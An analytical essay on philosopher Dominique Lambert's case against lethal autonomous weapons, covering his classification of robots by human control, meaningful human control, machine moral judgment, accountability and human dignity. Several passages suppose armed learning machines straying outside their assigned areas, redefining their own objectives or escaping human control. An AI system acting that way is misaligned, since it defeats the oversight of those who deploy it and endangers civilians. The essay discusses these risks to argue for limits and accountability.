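# Dominique Lambert's arguments against lethal autonomous weapons systems

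## Who Lambert is and which weapons he would ban

Dominique Lambert is a philosopher and physicist at the University of Namur in Belgium. He argues that people must not hand the decision to kill over to machines. He writes about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He writes as a Catholic and draws on papal teaching as well as on Aristotle, Kant and the French philosophers Paul Ricœur and Emmanuel Levinas, but soldiers and diplomats are a large part of his audience. Before he raises any moral objection, he asks a fairly technical question about what people still control when such a weapon is operating.

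### Career and writings

Lambert has doctorates in physics (1988) and philosophy (1996) and has belonged to the science class of the Royal Academy of Belgium since 2005, according to the University of Namur staff page *Dominique Lambert*. He has taught logic to philosophers and law students. In 2003–2004 he lectured at the Gregorian University in Rome on the limitations of formal languages, a topic he returns to in his doubts about programmed ethics. Robotics is a modest part of his work. His Namur research profile lists the ethics of robotics among his fields, but the recent publications on it concern quantum measurement, cosmology, theology and Catholic thinkers such as Teilhard de Chardin.

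Lambert has written about armed robots since at least 2011, when he contributed a chapter on the officer's ethics to a French book about robots on the battlefield. The English version, *The Irreducible and Complementary Place of Officer's Ethics*, appeared in a volume from Fort Leavenworth in Kansas and the Saint-Cyr schools, which train French army officers. Lambert is an associate researcher at the Saint-Cyr research centre, the CReC. He wrote *L'intelligence artificielle* (2019), an article on AI as a new challenge for ethics, with Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo. In 2020, the two joined three other authors in a book on the robotisation of armies, with a preface by a general.

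Lambert makes most of his case in two texts. The longer is a three-part report for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, a Catholic body just outside Geneva. It appears in the working paper *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2017), edited by Alice de La Rochefoucauld and Stefano Saldi. The first part covers LAWS, the second covers soldiers whose bodies or minds are "augmented" by drugs, implants or machines, and the third gives a ten-point ethical checklist for both technologies. The shorter text, *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), covers autonomous weapons in high-intensity combat. It carries a notice that it does not state the official position of the French army.

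### The Geneva debate and the Holy See's paper

The Caritas report contributed to the diplomatic debate on LAWS, which states have held in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the GGE* (2025), from ISMLLW, a society of military lawyers, traces the debate from informal meetings to a Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Much of the debate concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, especially three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution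 requires attackers to take feasible steps, such as checking the target, to spare civilians. Lambert accepts all three rules but considers them insufficient, because lasting peace between nations requires more than lawful fighting.

The Holy See takes part in these talks, and its mission in Geneva issued an unsigned paper on the ethics of LAWS on 16 April 2015. This was during the second experts' meeting, which ran from 13 to 17 April according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says states had authorized that meeting only to discuss the questions.

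The 2015 paper and Lambert's signed report have much in common. Both define a robot by its sensors, its processors and its means of acting on the world. As an example of misplaced trust in machines, both cite programs that calculate risks but neglect very rare catastrophes. Both borrow Ricœur's idea of the judge who humanises the law. Both also include the principle that a technology meant to serve people must not diminish what makes them human, which the Holy See calls anthropological coherence and Lambert calls anthropological consistency, or non-contradiction.

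The 2015 paper has to count as the Holy See's alone, because the evidence doesn't settle whether Lambert helped to write it. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint it under the mission's name alone, and their volume nowhere mentions him as its author or as an adviser to the delegation. For the principle of non-contradiction, Lambert cites his own 2015 article in the *Revue des Questions Scientifiques*, not the Holy See's paper. The recorded links between him and the mission date from 2017. Father Antoine Abi Ghanem, who wrote the volume's editorial with Saldi for the mission, also translated Lambert's report on LAWS into English. De La Rochefoucauld, the foundation's director, closes her introduction to the Holy See's documents with Lambert's own final sentences, almost word for word. People close to the mission therefore knew and approved of his work by 2017, two years after the paper.

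### How he sorts robots

Lambert starts from the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets unaided. He finds this definition too coarse because it groups together machines that differ greatly in what their users can know about them.

An automatic machine gives a planned response to a known stimulus, and its user can predict every action. The user of an autonomous machine cannot predict the particular action but may still know the full range of possible ones. Lambert compares this to tossing a coin, which has an unpredictable result but only two possible ones. With what Lambert calls an "innovative" machine, users no longer know the limits of what it may do, because it learns without supervision or rewrites its own program. It might do the latter with a genetic algorithm, which makes a series of alterations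 to the code and keeps the version best adapted to the task.

Lambert classifies a weapon by looking at four processes: programming the machine, piloting it, supervising the piloting when the machine steers itself, and the machine's learning, if it learns. In each process people can keep full control, keep partial or intermittent control, or give up control. Engineers and diplomats call these positions in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, and Lambert organized a lecture, *From Ethics of Robotics to Ethics of Robots*, around the same labels. In the Caritas report he combines positions and processes as follows, where "yes" means a person is engaged in the process.

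| Human position | Supervises programming | Pilots | Supervises piloting | Supervises learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On the loop | Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes or no |
| Out of the loop | Yes or no | No | No | Yes or no |

The entries marked "yes or no" matter most, because Lambert uses them to split the familiar categories. He ends up with four types of robot:

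- Controlled: a person has complete control of the programming, the piloting and the learning.
- Supervised: the robot steers itself, but a person can step in. Supervision is strong if people also control the programming and learning, and weak if they do not.
- Autonomous: nobody can step in. The robot is weakly autonomous if people still control its programming and learning, and strongly autonomous if they do not.
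- Innovative: no human supervises the programming or the learning, so nobody knows the full range of the robot's behaviour.

The innovative type overlaps with the others, since every weakly supervised robot and every strongly autonomous robot is also innovative. The term "weakly autonomous" can mislead, because it may describe a weapon that nobody can call back.

### Three weapons

Lambert's ban would not cover remotely piloted drones. A person flies the drone and decides when it fires, so it is a controlled robot with a human in the loop. Lambert put most of the aerial drones in use in 2017 in this class. He objects to drones on other grounds, including the fear they cause among people who live beneath them.

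Another example is a munition that uses an image recogniser to search an area for tanks. Its engineers trained the recogniser on pictures they had chosen, tested it and froze it before delivery. After launch, nobody can recall the munition, and no one pilots it or supervises the piloting, so the human is out of the loop. But people controlled the programming and the learning. By Lambert's definitions, the munition is weakly autonomous and not innovative.

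That verdict is open to doubt. Lambert treats a machine as non-innovative when people know all its possible behaviours, at least statistically, and he assumes that supervising the learning secures this knowledge, which may not be true of a trained recogniser. The engineers know that the munition will either strike or hold off, and they know its error rate on their test pictures. They do not know which unfamiliar objects it will mistake for a tank, or in what light or under what camouflage. Lambert argues that people who lose control of the learning no longer know how the machine will behave, but he does not show that keeping control is enough to give them that knowledge.

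The Holy See was stricter in a working paper of April 2016, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi also reprint. The paper accepts human control of a partly autonomous robot as significant only if someone can switch off the autonomous mode at any time and people completely know the environment and all the robot's possible behaviours. The munition does not meet the first condition, so human control of it would not count as significant.

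Lambert assumes that people can recover a physical robot after it has acted, so he excludes cruise missiles. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude every single-use munition. He can hardly have intended that, since such weapons raise the same problem of unsupervised targeting that he describes.

A swarm that keeps learning in the field, with nobody choosing what it learns from or checking the result, is clearly innovative. Lambert would call it weakly supervised if its commander can still recall it and strongly autonomous otherwise. He worries that a self-learning machine comes to treat whatever is frequent around it as normal. He points to programs that were exposed to constant racist and warlike talk and soon reproduced it. An armed machine could similarly learn conduct that law or morality forbids, stray outside its assigned area, or redefine its own objectives.

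### Why a stop button is not enough

The delegations in Geneva often appeal to meaningful human control, the standard that people must effectively control the use of force, but they disagree about what it requires. Lambert requires at least strong supervision, in which people can intervene in the weapon's piloting and also control its programming and learning.

His reason is that an operator who can only interrupt a machine does not know what it can do. The operator may not recognise a dangerous action as it begins, and has had no say in what made the machine prone to it. Lambert compares this with supervising troops "from the outside" when poor training has left them unreliable, which he considers irresponsible. In his view, people truly determine what a weapon does only while they keep control of the things that shape its behaviour.

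Even strong supervision may give a person no real control, because a supervised machine acts first and the person steps in afterwards, if at all. When the machine is fast, the operator may have time only to observe the damage. Lambert expects this in many "critical but frequent situations", and he says that such an operator is in practice out of the loop. This is a good point, but it complicates his own scheme, because a weapon's class then depends on the fight as well as on the design. For example, an operator may be able to supervise a gun firing on a slow convoy but not the same gun firing at incoming missiles. Lambert advises great caution about supervised weapons for this reason, but he names no minimum reaction time and proposes no test by which a commander could tell whether supervision is real.

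### How far the ban reaches

Lambert states his ban several times in the conclusion of the Caritas report, but its scope varies. He would "certainly dismiss" innovative armed robots. He then calls on states to consider prohibiting research on armed robots that nobody pilots or supervises and whose programming or learning nobody masters, which covers only strongly autonomous robots. Later he would prohibit innovative armed robots "in all cases", which includes weakly supervised robots, even those with a recall button. Earlier in the report, he also wants military policing operations to avoid innovative robots that carry tasers or tear gas, so his objection is not limited to lethal weapons. He would not restrict civilian research on innovative machines.

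None of these sentences covers the munition with the frozen recogniser. But Lambert ends by saying that "vital decisions for the human person cannot be delegated to objects", and adds that LAWS and highly innovative armed robots contradict this requirement. The munition is an object, and it determines who dies once it is launched. It also lacks strong supervision, because nobody supervises its piloting.

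Lambert's ban can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, he bans innovative weapons and leaves weakly autonomous ones to further scrutiny. This fits the wording of the ban and his remark that law and ethics must take account of robots that are weakly autonomous without being innovative. On the wide reading, he bans every weapon that attacks people without effective supervision. This agrees better with his principles, because he requires that a weapon's piloting be supervised. But it makes the category of innovative weapons, which he defined carefully, largely irrelevant to what the ban covers.

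He probably singled it out because he thought states were closest to agreeing on it. He remarks that states can fairly easily agree to reject weapons that might turn on their owners. De La Rochefoucauld writes that the Holy See's mission sought a treaty banning LAWS "as defined in the first part" of the volume. That part contains both the broad American definition and Lambert's narrower category, so the phrase doesn't specify which weapons the treaty would cover.

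The Holy See's own 2015 formula is simpler. It covers weapons that combine lethal capacity with a possible loss of effective human control, and it expressly includes automatic weapons that could escape control. Applying it means deciding only whether people could lose control of the munition, not whether it is innovative.

### The swarm problem

In 2017, Lambert saw that a ban would meet the most resistance from states that want autonomous weapons to deter or repel an attack by so many weapons at once, from so many directions, that human defenders could not respond. He answered then mainly by warning of an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. In the 2022 paper, he addresses the military problem itself.

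Lambert concedes that people could not counter such an attack, even with computer aids to decision, because doing so far exceeds human powers of perception and thought. A state that renounces autonomous defences therefore puts its security at risk. Drawing on physics, he warns that adopting them is also dangerous, because when many machines interact, collective behaviour can emerge that no one planned. Positive feedback can amplify a small disturbance into a disaster, and two opposing swarms can drive each other into conduct that neither side expected. Unsupervised learning during the battle adds to the risk.

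This goes beyond Lambert's 2017 classification, which sorted machines individually. A swarm might behave in ways nobody foresaw even if every unit in it has a fixed, well-understood program.

Lambert refuses to choose between becoming barbaric and staying passive. He wants prevention first, through diplomacy and legal review of new weapons. Next he proposes international cooperation on intelligence, using AI to detect threats early, perhaps modelled on the organisation set up under the nuclear test-ban treaty. Last, he considers it legitimate to prepare robotic systems purely to defend people and installations, and to delegate certain powers to them. He requires that the machine strictly carry out the intentions of the authorities who deployed it, and that international humanitarian law continue to apply. Military and political purposes must limit its possible behaviour, rather than leaving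 it to the system's own "pure inventiveness". What the machine does must remain recognisably what its commanders set out to do, which Lambert calls the permanent preservation of the meaning of actions.

In the terms of 2017, he accepts a weakly autonomous weapon for defence, with known bounds and no free learning. He still asks for effective and meaningful human supervision. But if an attack is too fast for any human, people can hardly supervise the weapon by stepping in during the fight. Most of the supervision must take place beforehand, when they decide what the system may do. He allows for this when he writes that the link between the authority and the weapon may be direct or may rest on a well-studied division of work between human and machine. This is a change from the Caritas report, in which the power to intervene was part of the minimum.

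Whether this permission also contradicts his rule about vital decisions depends on what the system shoots at. If it destroys only missiles and unmanned drones, no machine decides to kill anyone, although falling wreckage may kill people. If it may also fire on crewed aircraft, a machine makes life-and-death decisions within limits people set in advance. Lambert permits such systems only for defence and the protection of people and installations, but he does not restrict them to unmanned targets.

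## Why he thinks machines cannot make lawful and moral judgments in war

Limits that people set in advance are useful only if the machine can apply them properly once the fighting starts, and Lambert thinks that in hard cases it cannot. He draws largely on the philosophy of law, comparing what a judge does with what a logical procedure can do.

### From the rule to the case

The rules of war need interpreting before anyone can apply them. The rule of proportionality, for example, gives no figure above which harm to civilians is "excessive". In the Caritas report, Lambert writes that applying such principles takes an understanding of context that goes "well beyond the potentialities of the algorithms".

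Someone must also classify the facts, because a rule about combatants can be applied only after someone has decided whether the person in view is a combatant. The French scholar Jeangène Vilmer (2012), in *Robots létaux autonomes*, gives the example of civilians, who lose their protection when they "participate directly in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) needed a guide of about a hundred pages to clarify that phrase.

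Even after the facts of a situation have been classified, the rules may conflict or fail to cover it. Lambert says a person must sometimes step outside the rules to preserve the spirit behind them. The Holy See made the same point in a 2015 paper and asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules.

Prudential judgment, the practical ability to apply general principles well to a particular case, fills these gaps. Lambert discusses it only briefly in his signed text. He cites a passage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* where Aristotle distinguishes prudence from mathematical reasoning and says that young people can excel at geometry but still lack prudence, which takes experience. He draws on Chaïm Perelman, the Belgian philosopher who studied legal reasoning as a form of argument, for the view that formal logic, including deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), cannot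 fully model what lawyers do. He also quotes the French jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty, who expects robots to become indispensable in managing complex legal systems. But she thinks justice also depends on doubt, since a court may acquit because it is unsure, or decline to judge so that enemies can be reconciled.

The Holy See's paper gives the fuller account and draws on Thomas Aquinas as well as Aristotle. It describes two levels of interpretation: what the law means, and which features of the people and the situation are relevant to it. People acquire prudence by comparing the situations they have met. One sentence in the English version equates this capacity with pure deduction, but that contradicts the surrounding text, so a "not" seems to be missing. Lambert says a machine facing a dilemma generally does no better than a person, while the Holy See calls the best machines "more helpless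 than human beings".

### A fighter who surrenders with a gun in hand

Lambert gives the example of a fighter who is surrendering but still holds a gun in a non-offensive manner. An image recogniser can detect the man and the gun, and the gun is a sign that he is a lawful target. But the law forbids attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and commits no hostile act, so the machine has to work out why he has lowered the gun. He may be giving up, moving to a better position or setting a trap, and the evidence lies in his posture, his companions and what happened a minute earlier.

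Suppose commanders have also told the machine to accept a surrender only when the weapon is on the ground, and this man's wounded arm is caught in the weapon's sling. Shooting him would follow the letter of the order but violate its purpose, which is to spare people who have stopped fighting.

Just before the example, Lambert writes that robots should always be able to tell combatants from non-combatants "without resorting to human judgment". This makes more sense as a condition that an unsupervised robot would have to meet than as a recommendation, because a recommendation would contradict the rest of his report and he immediately calls the idea problematic. The translation may have made his meaning unclear.

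The example shows that the decision is hard, but not that only a human can make it well. A frightened soldier has a strong motive to shoot a man with a gun.

### Machines without fear

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin builds his case on that weakness. As Jeangène Vilmer sets it out, a soldier in danger may use excessive force to survive, but a machine has no instinct of self-preservation, so it could wait until the man with the rifle took aim. It also would not take revenge, whereas at Haditha in November 2005, US Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians after an attack on a convoy. Stress makes people disregard information that contradicts what they already believe, but it would not affect a machine in this way. Because its sensors can work in the dark and through walls, a machine might detect civilians in a building and refuse an order to destroy it. It could also film the soldiers beside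 it and report their violations.

In 2006, Arkin won three years of funding from the US Army Research Office to develop an artificial conscience for such robots. When the funding ended, he said that, with enough money, he could produce "ethical" ones within ten or twenty years.

The case for autonomous weapons requires only that a machine break the law less often than soldiers do in the same circumstances. Such a machine would spare people whom soldiers would have killed, and anyone who rejects this argument has to justify those deaths.

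In 2012, Jeangène Vilmer himself held that nobody could turn moral judgment into an algorithm, "today or tomorrow". He counted machines' lack of emotion as a defect, because people whose brain injuries stop them feeling emotions judge moral questions badly. In *Terminator Ethics* (2014), he preferred regulating these weapons to banning them in advance. In his English essay of the same name (2015), he allows that they could respect the laws of war better than humans. But he still thinks that roboticists exaggerate how easily they can convert legal rules into code, and that neither side can prove its forecast.

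Lambert grants that a properly programmed machine might refrain from reprisals in some cases, but says it might also malfunction or give too much weight to military utility. He finds the loss of confidence in human beings behind the proposal to use such machines more serious. He believes that moral and legal education can be very effective against torture, rape and other abuses, even in critical situations, and that a well-trained soldier can then act as a "fuse" that cuts off the current of blind violence.

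He offers no evidence of how well such training works, and the killers at Haditha were trained Marines. His fuse argument is stronger when applied to orders than to temper, although Lambert does not develop it that way. A commander who wants a massacre needs many people to obey, and some may refuse. Identical machines will all carry out the order unless someone has programmed them not to, and whoever controls the software can remove that restriction.

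Many of the benefits Arkin describes do not require the machine to decide to fire. A machine could warn a soldier that a building is full of civilians, or even block the strike, while a person made every decision to attack. Lambert welcomes machines that help people decide but objects to machines that impose a decision, so he might hesitate to let a machine block a strike but would probably accept the warning.

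### Ethics as software

Lambert also doubts that anyone could write the software Arkin had in mind. Programmers would first have to choose an ethical theory, and he thinks utilitarianism is the only one they can really implement, because it ranks actions by the well-being they produce and so already takes the form of a calculation. But the quantities are arbitrary, since groups disagree about what well-being is and there is no obvious way to put a number on a life. Programmers must also decide how far into the future to count consequences. A model can estimate the risk to civilians, but Lambert denies that an algorithm can settle how much risk is acceptable.

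His claim about utilitarianism is too strong. Arkin wanted robots to comply with IHL, and much of that law consists of prohibitions. A program can treat the ban on attacking a hospital as absolute without measuring anyone's well-being, provided it can recognise the hospital and tell whether it is still protected. The objection is stronger for proportionality, which does require weighing. The Holy See argued in a 2016 working paper that a machine able to apply distinction would still fail at proportionality because the concepts involved cannot be quantified. Human commanders have no scale for these concepts either. They judge what risk is acceptable, and they could do the same for a machine before launching it.

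Lambert adds that the internal limits of formal systems can prevent a computer from finding the ethically best option, even in ideal situations. He cites *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014), which describes a robot guarding a railway. An engineer with a bad record has written new software for the switches and hands over its complete source code. The robot must release her if the software can never direct a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her if it can. The code determines the right answer, but no algorithm can find that answer for every possible program.

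The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take any program's text, check whether that program stops when run on its own text, then loop forever if it does and stop if it does not. Run on its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

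Englert and colleagues apply this to the railway. For any program and input, they construct software that runs the program on that input for as many steps as there are digits in the software's own input. The software performs the forbidden action only if the program stops within those steps. Some input to the software therefore triggers the forbidden action if and only if the original program eventually stops. A robot that could always identify dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem.

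The theorem shows that every computer must fail in some cases of this kind. Englert and colleagues leave open how rare such cases are and make no claim about a human guard, who might be equally baffled by the code. As a partial remedy, they recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. The theorem supports Lambert's cautious wording, but it gives no reason to prefer a human judge and has little to do with recognizing a gesture of surrender. It is more relevant to his worry about unpredictable weapons, because the same limit applies to anyone trying to verify the robot's own software.

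### Machines that learn from examples

Lambert wrote mostly about programs that apply rules. The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 learn from huge numbers of examples, and nobody writes out definitions of "excessive" or "surrender" for them. Given a legal rule and a description of a scene, they can argue for an interpretation, point out a conflict with another rule and explain why a literal reading would defeat the rule's purpose. In 2015 the Holy See objected that understanding context is "not really programmable", but these systems acquire much of that ability without anyone programming it step by step. The Holy See also saw no way to choose which situations a machine should remember as a guide to later ones. Training now does much of that selection statistically.

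Lambert did consider machines that learn, and asked in which environments they should learn, for how long, and whose ethics their teachers would pass on. These are still good questions, since a system that has learned from peacetime pictures and written reports may misjudge a battlefield. A written description such as "a surrendering fighter holding a gun" also already contains the classification that a weapon would have to make from a few seconds of poor video, perhaps while an enemy was trying to deceive it.

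Lambert's deeper objection is that a machine can innovate only by following rules, including rules for changing its rules, while a person can break a rule because he or she understands its purpose. He draws on the French priest Dominique Dubarle, who argued in 1950 that a machine "thinks" only by virtue of human thought outside it. But a neural network need not apply a law rigidly just because it carries out prescribed arithmetic. Brain cells also follow regular chemistry, and people can still apply rules flexibly. Lambert concedes that new kinds of machines might get around some limits of formal languages, but he adds that even a machine that passed every test of intelligence would only be imitating a human being.

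Lambert tends to conflate the claims that machines cannot judge well now, that they never could, and that they should not decide even if they could judge well.

Tests can settle much of the claim about present machines. Soldiers and machines could face the same scenes with the same sensors and time limits, and reviewers who did not know which was which could count the unlawful attacks. Such a test suits distinction, where there is usually a fact to check, such as whether a man was surrendering, better than proportionality, where experts disagree about the right answer. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, complained that many claims on both sides could not be tested because there was no data or precedent. Trials could supply some of the data, but the results would go out of date with each generation of machines, as Lambert's 2017 observations have.

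The claim that machines could never judge well is harder to support, because however many machines fail, a single reliable one would refute it. Lambert can reply that such a machine would only imitate prudence. But that reply is no longer about how well the machine decides, and a surrendering fighter would be just as safe if the imitation were perfect.

Whether machines should make these decisions, even if they judged well, is a moral question that no test can settle. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, speaking for the Holy See in Geneva in 2014, said that technical compliance with distinction and proportionality, "even if possible, is not sufficient". The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) likewise describes the matter as a moral line and warns that talk of "thresholds" can obscure it. Jeangène Vilmer objects that people who call delegation unacceptable in principle are begging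 the question. If the target is lawful, he asks, why should it matter whether a human or a machine kills it? An account of prudence cannot answer him, because it concerns the quality of the decision, so Lambert has to rely on what he says about responsibility and the human person.

### Law as a minimum

This is also why Lambert considers compliance with IHL necessary but insufficient. The Holy See's 2015 paper gives the example of armed robots that constantly fly over a town, which might satisfy distinction and proportionality but still traumatise the people below.

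In the Caritas report, Lambert leaves this moral remainder outside the law, but in 2022 he looks for a legal place for it, using two provisions that the report does not mention. One is Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers superfluous injury, the immunity of non-combatants, proportionality and harm to the environment. Lambert wants similar international procedures, early enough to stop weapons that might escape human control.

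The existing reviews have gaps, some of which Jeangène Vilmer pointed out in 2012. It is unclear whether Article 36 binds states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, Israel and India. Surveillance craft do not need a review, but states can arm them later, as the United States did with the Predator drone after September 2001. A weapon that keeps learning in the field poses a similar problem, because its behaviour may change after the review.

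The other provision Lambert cites is the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. In cases no treaty covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lambert insists that weapons reviews take the clause into account, and he interprets it as natural law. In his view, respect for persons does not depend on the laws of a particular state, because it belongs to the conscience of all humanity. Distinction, proportionality and precaution are then the minimum a weapon must satisfy. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the American law professor O'Connell likewise connects the efforts of the Vatican and secular campaigners to ban LAWS with natural law.

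In *Terminator Ethics*, Jeangène Vilmer treats the Martens clause only as a reminder that other international norms still apply when no convention covers a technology, and he denies that it justifies a ban. The wording supports his reading, since the clause names no weapon and supplies no test. Lambert gets more from the clause by bringing in natural law, a moral theory that governments need not share. A state that rejects natural law can accept the clause, carry out its Article 36 review in good faith and still approve an autonomous weapon.

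## What he says about responsibility and human dignity

Jeangène Vilmer asked why it should matter whether a human or a machine kills a lawful target. Lambert begins his answer by asking who has to account for the death.

### Hiding behind the machine

In the Caritas report, Lambert accepts that, in principle, using an intermediary does not change anyone's responsibility for a crime. A general who sends a robot to kill prisoners has murdered them. But Lambert worries about what happens in practice. When civilians die, the authority that deployed the weapon can blame a malfunction. Because the technology is complex, the authority's lawyers can keep requesting expert reports and prolong the trial so long that nobody is convicted. Lambert calls the robot a "technological screen" between the cause of an act of war and its effect.

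This is concealment of responsibility, in which somebody is responsible but can use the machine to avoid answering for it. It differs from the claim that there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is justly to blame.

Lambert thinks autonomous weapons may attract users because they can hide responsibility. A government that knowingly ignores civilians beside a valuable target incurs serious blame, but if it had used an autonomous weapon, it could plead an unforeseen fault. Unscrupulous or desperate groups might use robots for crimes they would not dare to commit directly. The Holy See's 2015 paper adds that sponsors of targeted killings might order them more readily if they felt safe from prosecution. Attackers may also deceive themselves. Lambert says they are no less responsible when they have no physical contact with the weapon, but they seem further removed from causing the harm.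 He finds it somewhat hypocritical to want lethal effects without seeming personally involved, and he sees the same hypocrisy, to some extent, in the use of anti-personnel mines.

Lambert takes the idea of diluted responsibility from an essay by Ricœur on the concept of responsibility. Ricœur argued that the further we extend responsibility to all the harm our actions might eventually cause, the harder it is to tell who caused any of it. Lambert applies this to machines, since each technical step between an order and a death obscures the connection between them.

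He also cites the computer scientist Gilles Dowek, who wrote in 2017 about accidents involving self-driving cars. Dowek argued that it is hard to pick out individuals in a continuum of objects that constantly exchange data. Lambert infers that it becomes almost impossible to identify the people responsible. This doesn't quite follow, because Dowek's difficulty is with telling the machines apart, and the people behind them remain distinct even when the machines are connected. Still, a network increases the number of people involved in the result, and each of them can blame the others.

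### A strike on a bus

In a hypothetical case, a commander orders a strike on rocket launchers hidden at the edge of a town. An operator launches an autonomous aircraft with instructions to find and destroy them within a set area. The aircraft attacks a bus with metal pipes on its roof and kills eleven passengers.

Lambert fears that a court will spend years examining accounts of the attack that may all be true, and convict nobody. The commander says he ordered an attack on rocket launchers with a weapon that had passed its legal review. The operator says she followed the order and had no time to intervene. The programmers say their recognition software met its specification and nobody had told them the army would use it near traffic. The manufacturer suspects bad data from another unit's sensor.

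Lambert would trace responsibility back to the authority that chose to use the weapon. The political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, reaches a similar view without any religious premise. The people who deploy an autonomous weapon cannot know that it will hit a particular bus, but they know it is likely to do something unforeseen, and they impose that risk on everyone nearby. They are responsible for taking that risk, whether it is reasonable or reckless.

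### Command responsibility

Two Belgian legal researchers, Berrendorf and Bontridder (2023), examined in *Le développement, le déploiement et l'utilisation d'un système d'armes létales autonome* whether military law already deals with such cases by holding commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing or about to commit a crime, and failed to do what they could to prevent or punish it.

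If the aircraft counts as the subordinate, the rule does not work. The law of war binds only humans, so a machine cannot commit a war crime, and no one can punish it. If the operator is the subordinate, the commander is liable only if she committed a crime that he could have foreseen. But she carried out what looked like a lawful order.

Her own guilt depends on her state of mind. The Statute generally requires that she meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted this strictly, requiring something close to certainty in the Bemba case in 2009 and stressing in the Lubanga case in 2012 that the text refers to what "will" occur, not what might. An operator who knew that the aircraft would hit civilians is therefore guilty, but one who knew only that it might probably is not. Programmers are liable if they deliberately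 built the weapon to attack civilians. Otherwise they are hard to prosecute, since large teams write such software and may be unable to explain what a learning system does.

A state's responsibility, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's intention. The state owes reparation if its forces broke IHL, although paying it does not identify who is to blame. Leveringhaus points out that the United States paid compensation even for the victims of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage among Afghan civilians.

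The bus passengers' families could also try to sue. In 2005 a Belgian appeal court accepted that the keeper of an automatic barrier was liable after its electronic eye failed to detect the bonnet of a car. In a similar claim, the families would have to prove a defect, and the aircraft may have worked as designed. Berrendorf and Bontridder add that victims of war will seldom be able to sue operators or manufacturers in distant industrialised countries.

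Command responsibility does not cover the case, and the reason is also a problem for Lambert. He imagines a guilty person who hides, but this commander may honestly say that he did not expect the aircraft to attack a bus. That could be a complete defence to a war crimes charge, without any delaying tactics. Lambert's principle about intermediaries holds in law for people who intend a crime, but for those who merely took a risk it is a moral claim that criminal law only partly supports.

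Berrendorf and Bontridder want the law adapted. They cite Lambert's warning that supposedly "intelligent" and "moral" machines could obscure who is truly responsible, and say liability rules must prevent this. They still think armies could lawfully use LAWS in narrowly defined circumstances and under meaningful human control.

### What a log could show

Machines also keep records, which might make responsibility easier to trace than it is among soldiers. The aircraft could store its video, the label it gave the bus, the limits the operator set and the name of the officer who approved the flight. Soldiers remember a fight less completely and have reasons to distort their accounts.

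Lambert does not discuss this objection, but in the Caritas report he calls for "proper traceability" in the use of military robots and strict identification of those responsible, which logs would help to provide. A good log would make it much harder to invent a malfunction. However, the army holds the records and may keep them secret. Even with a record that the system classified the bus as a launcher, a court would still have to decide whether the commander should have expected such a mistake.

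Governments could reduce these problems by giving outside investigators access to the logs and naming an accountable officer before each launch. Concealment is therefore a good reason to regulate autonomous weapons, but it justifies a ban only if states would not enforce such rules.

To Lambert, however, traceability means more than keeping records. In 2022 he tied it to his demand that a weapon always carry out what its commanders intend, so that they can answer for their acts at any moment. A perfect log of the attack on the bus would only record that the weapon had not done what its commanders intended.

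### Robots as legal persons

Blaming the machine would be easier still if the law treated it as a person. In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended studying whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" under civil law, responsible for making good the damage they cause. Lambert explains that legal personality in such schemes allows a compensation fund to be attached to the robot to pay victims. He opposes the idea for both civilian and military robots because the legal fiction hides the people who made the decisions.

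Lambert relies on Kant's distinction in *The Metaphysics of Morals* between persons, to whom we can impute actions, and things, to which we can impute nothing because they lack freedom. A robot is a thing, and Lambert thinks imputing a death to it would endanger the foundation of law. He also quotes COMECE, the commission of the European Union's Catholic bishops' conferences. The bishops objected that a human being's legal personality comes from existing as a human person, and that putting robots on the same level would conflict with everyone's right to recognition as a person before the law. They added that responsibility requires some capacity for freedom, which they described as "more than autonomy."

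Companies are a problem for this argument because they have no freedom in Kant's sense, yet they own property, pay damages and in Belgium can even face criminal charges. The law can evidently create artificial persons without confusing them with human beings. Lambert makes a stronger practical point that once a fund has paid on the robot's behalf, people have less reason to ask who sent it. Dowek's observation is also more useful here than in the argument about concealment, because if a swarm shares its data and decisions, it is unclear whether the legal person would be one drone, the whole swarm or the computer that coordinates it.

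For weapons, the diplomats in Geneva are on Lambert's side. Their guiding principles of 2019 rule out transferring accountability to machines.

### Four features of the person

Lambert would object to LAWS even if courts always identified the person responsible. His objection rests on the principle of anthropological consistency, under which technology must not diminish what makes people human. He counts human limits such as slowness and fatigue as part of what makes people human, since they can restrain violence. He applies the same principle to augmented soldiers, who might become remotely controlled tools.

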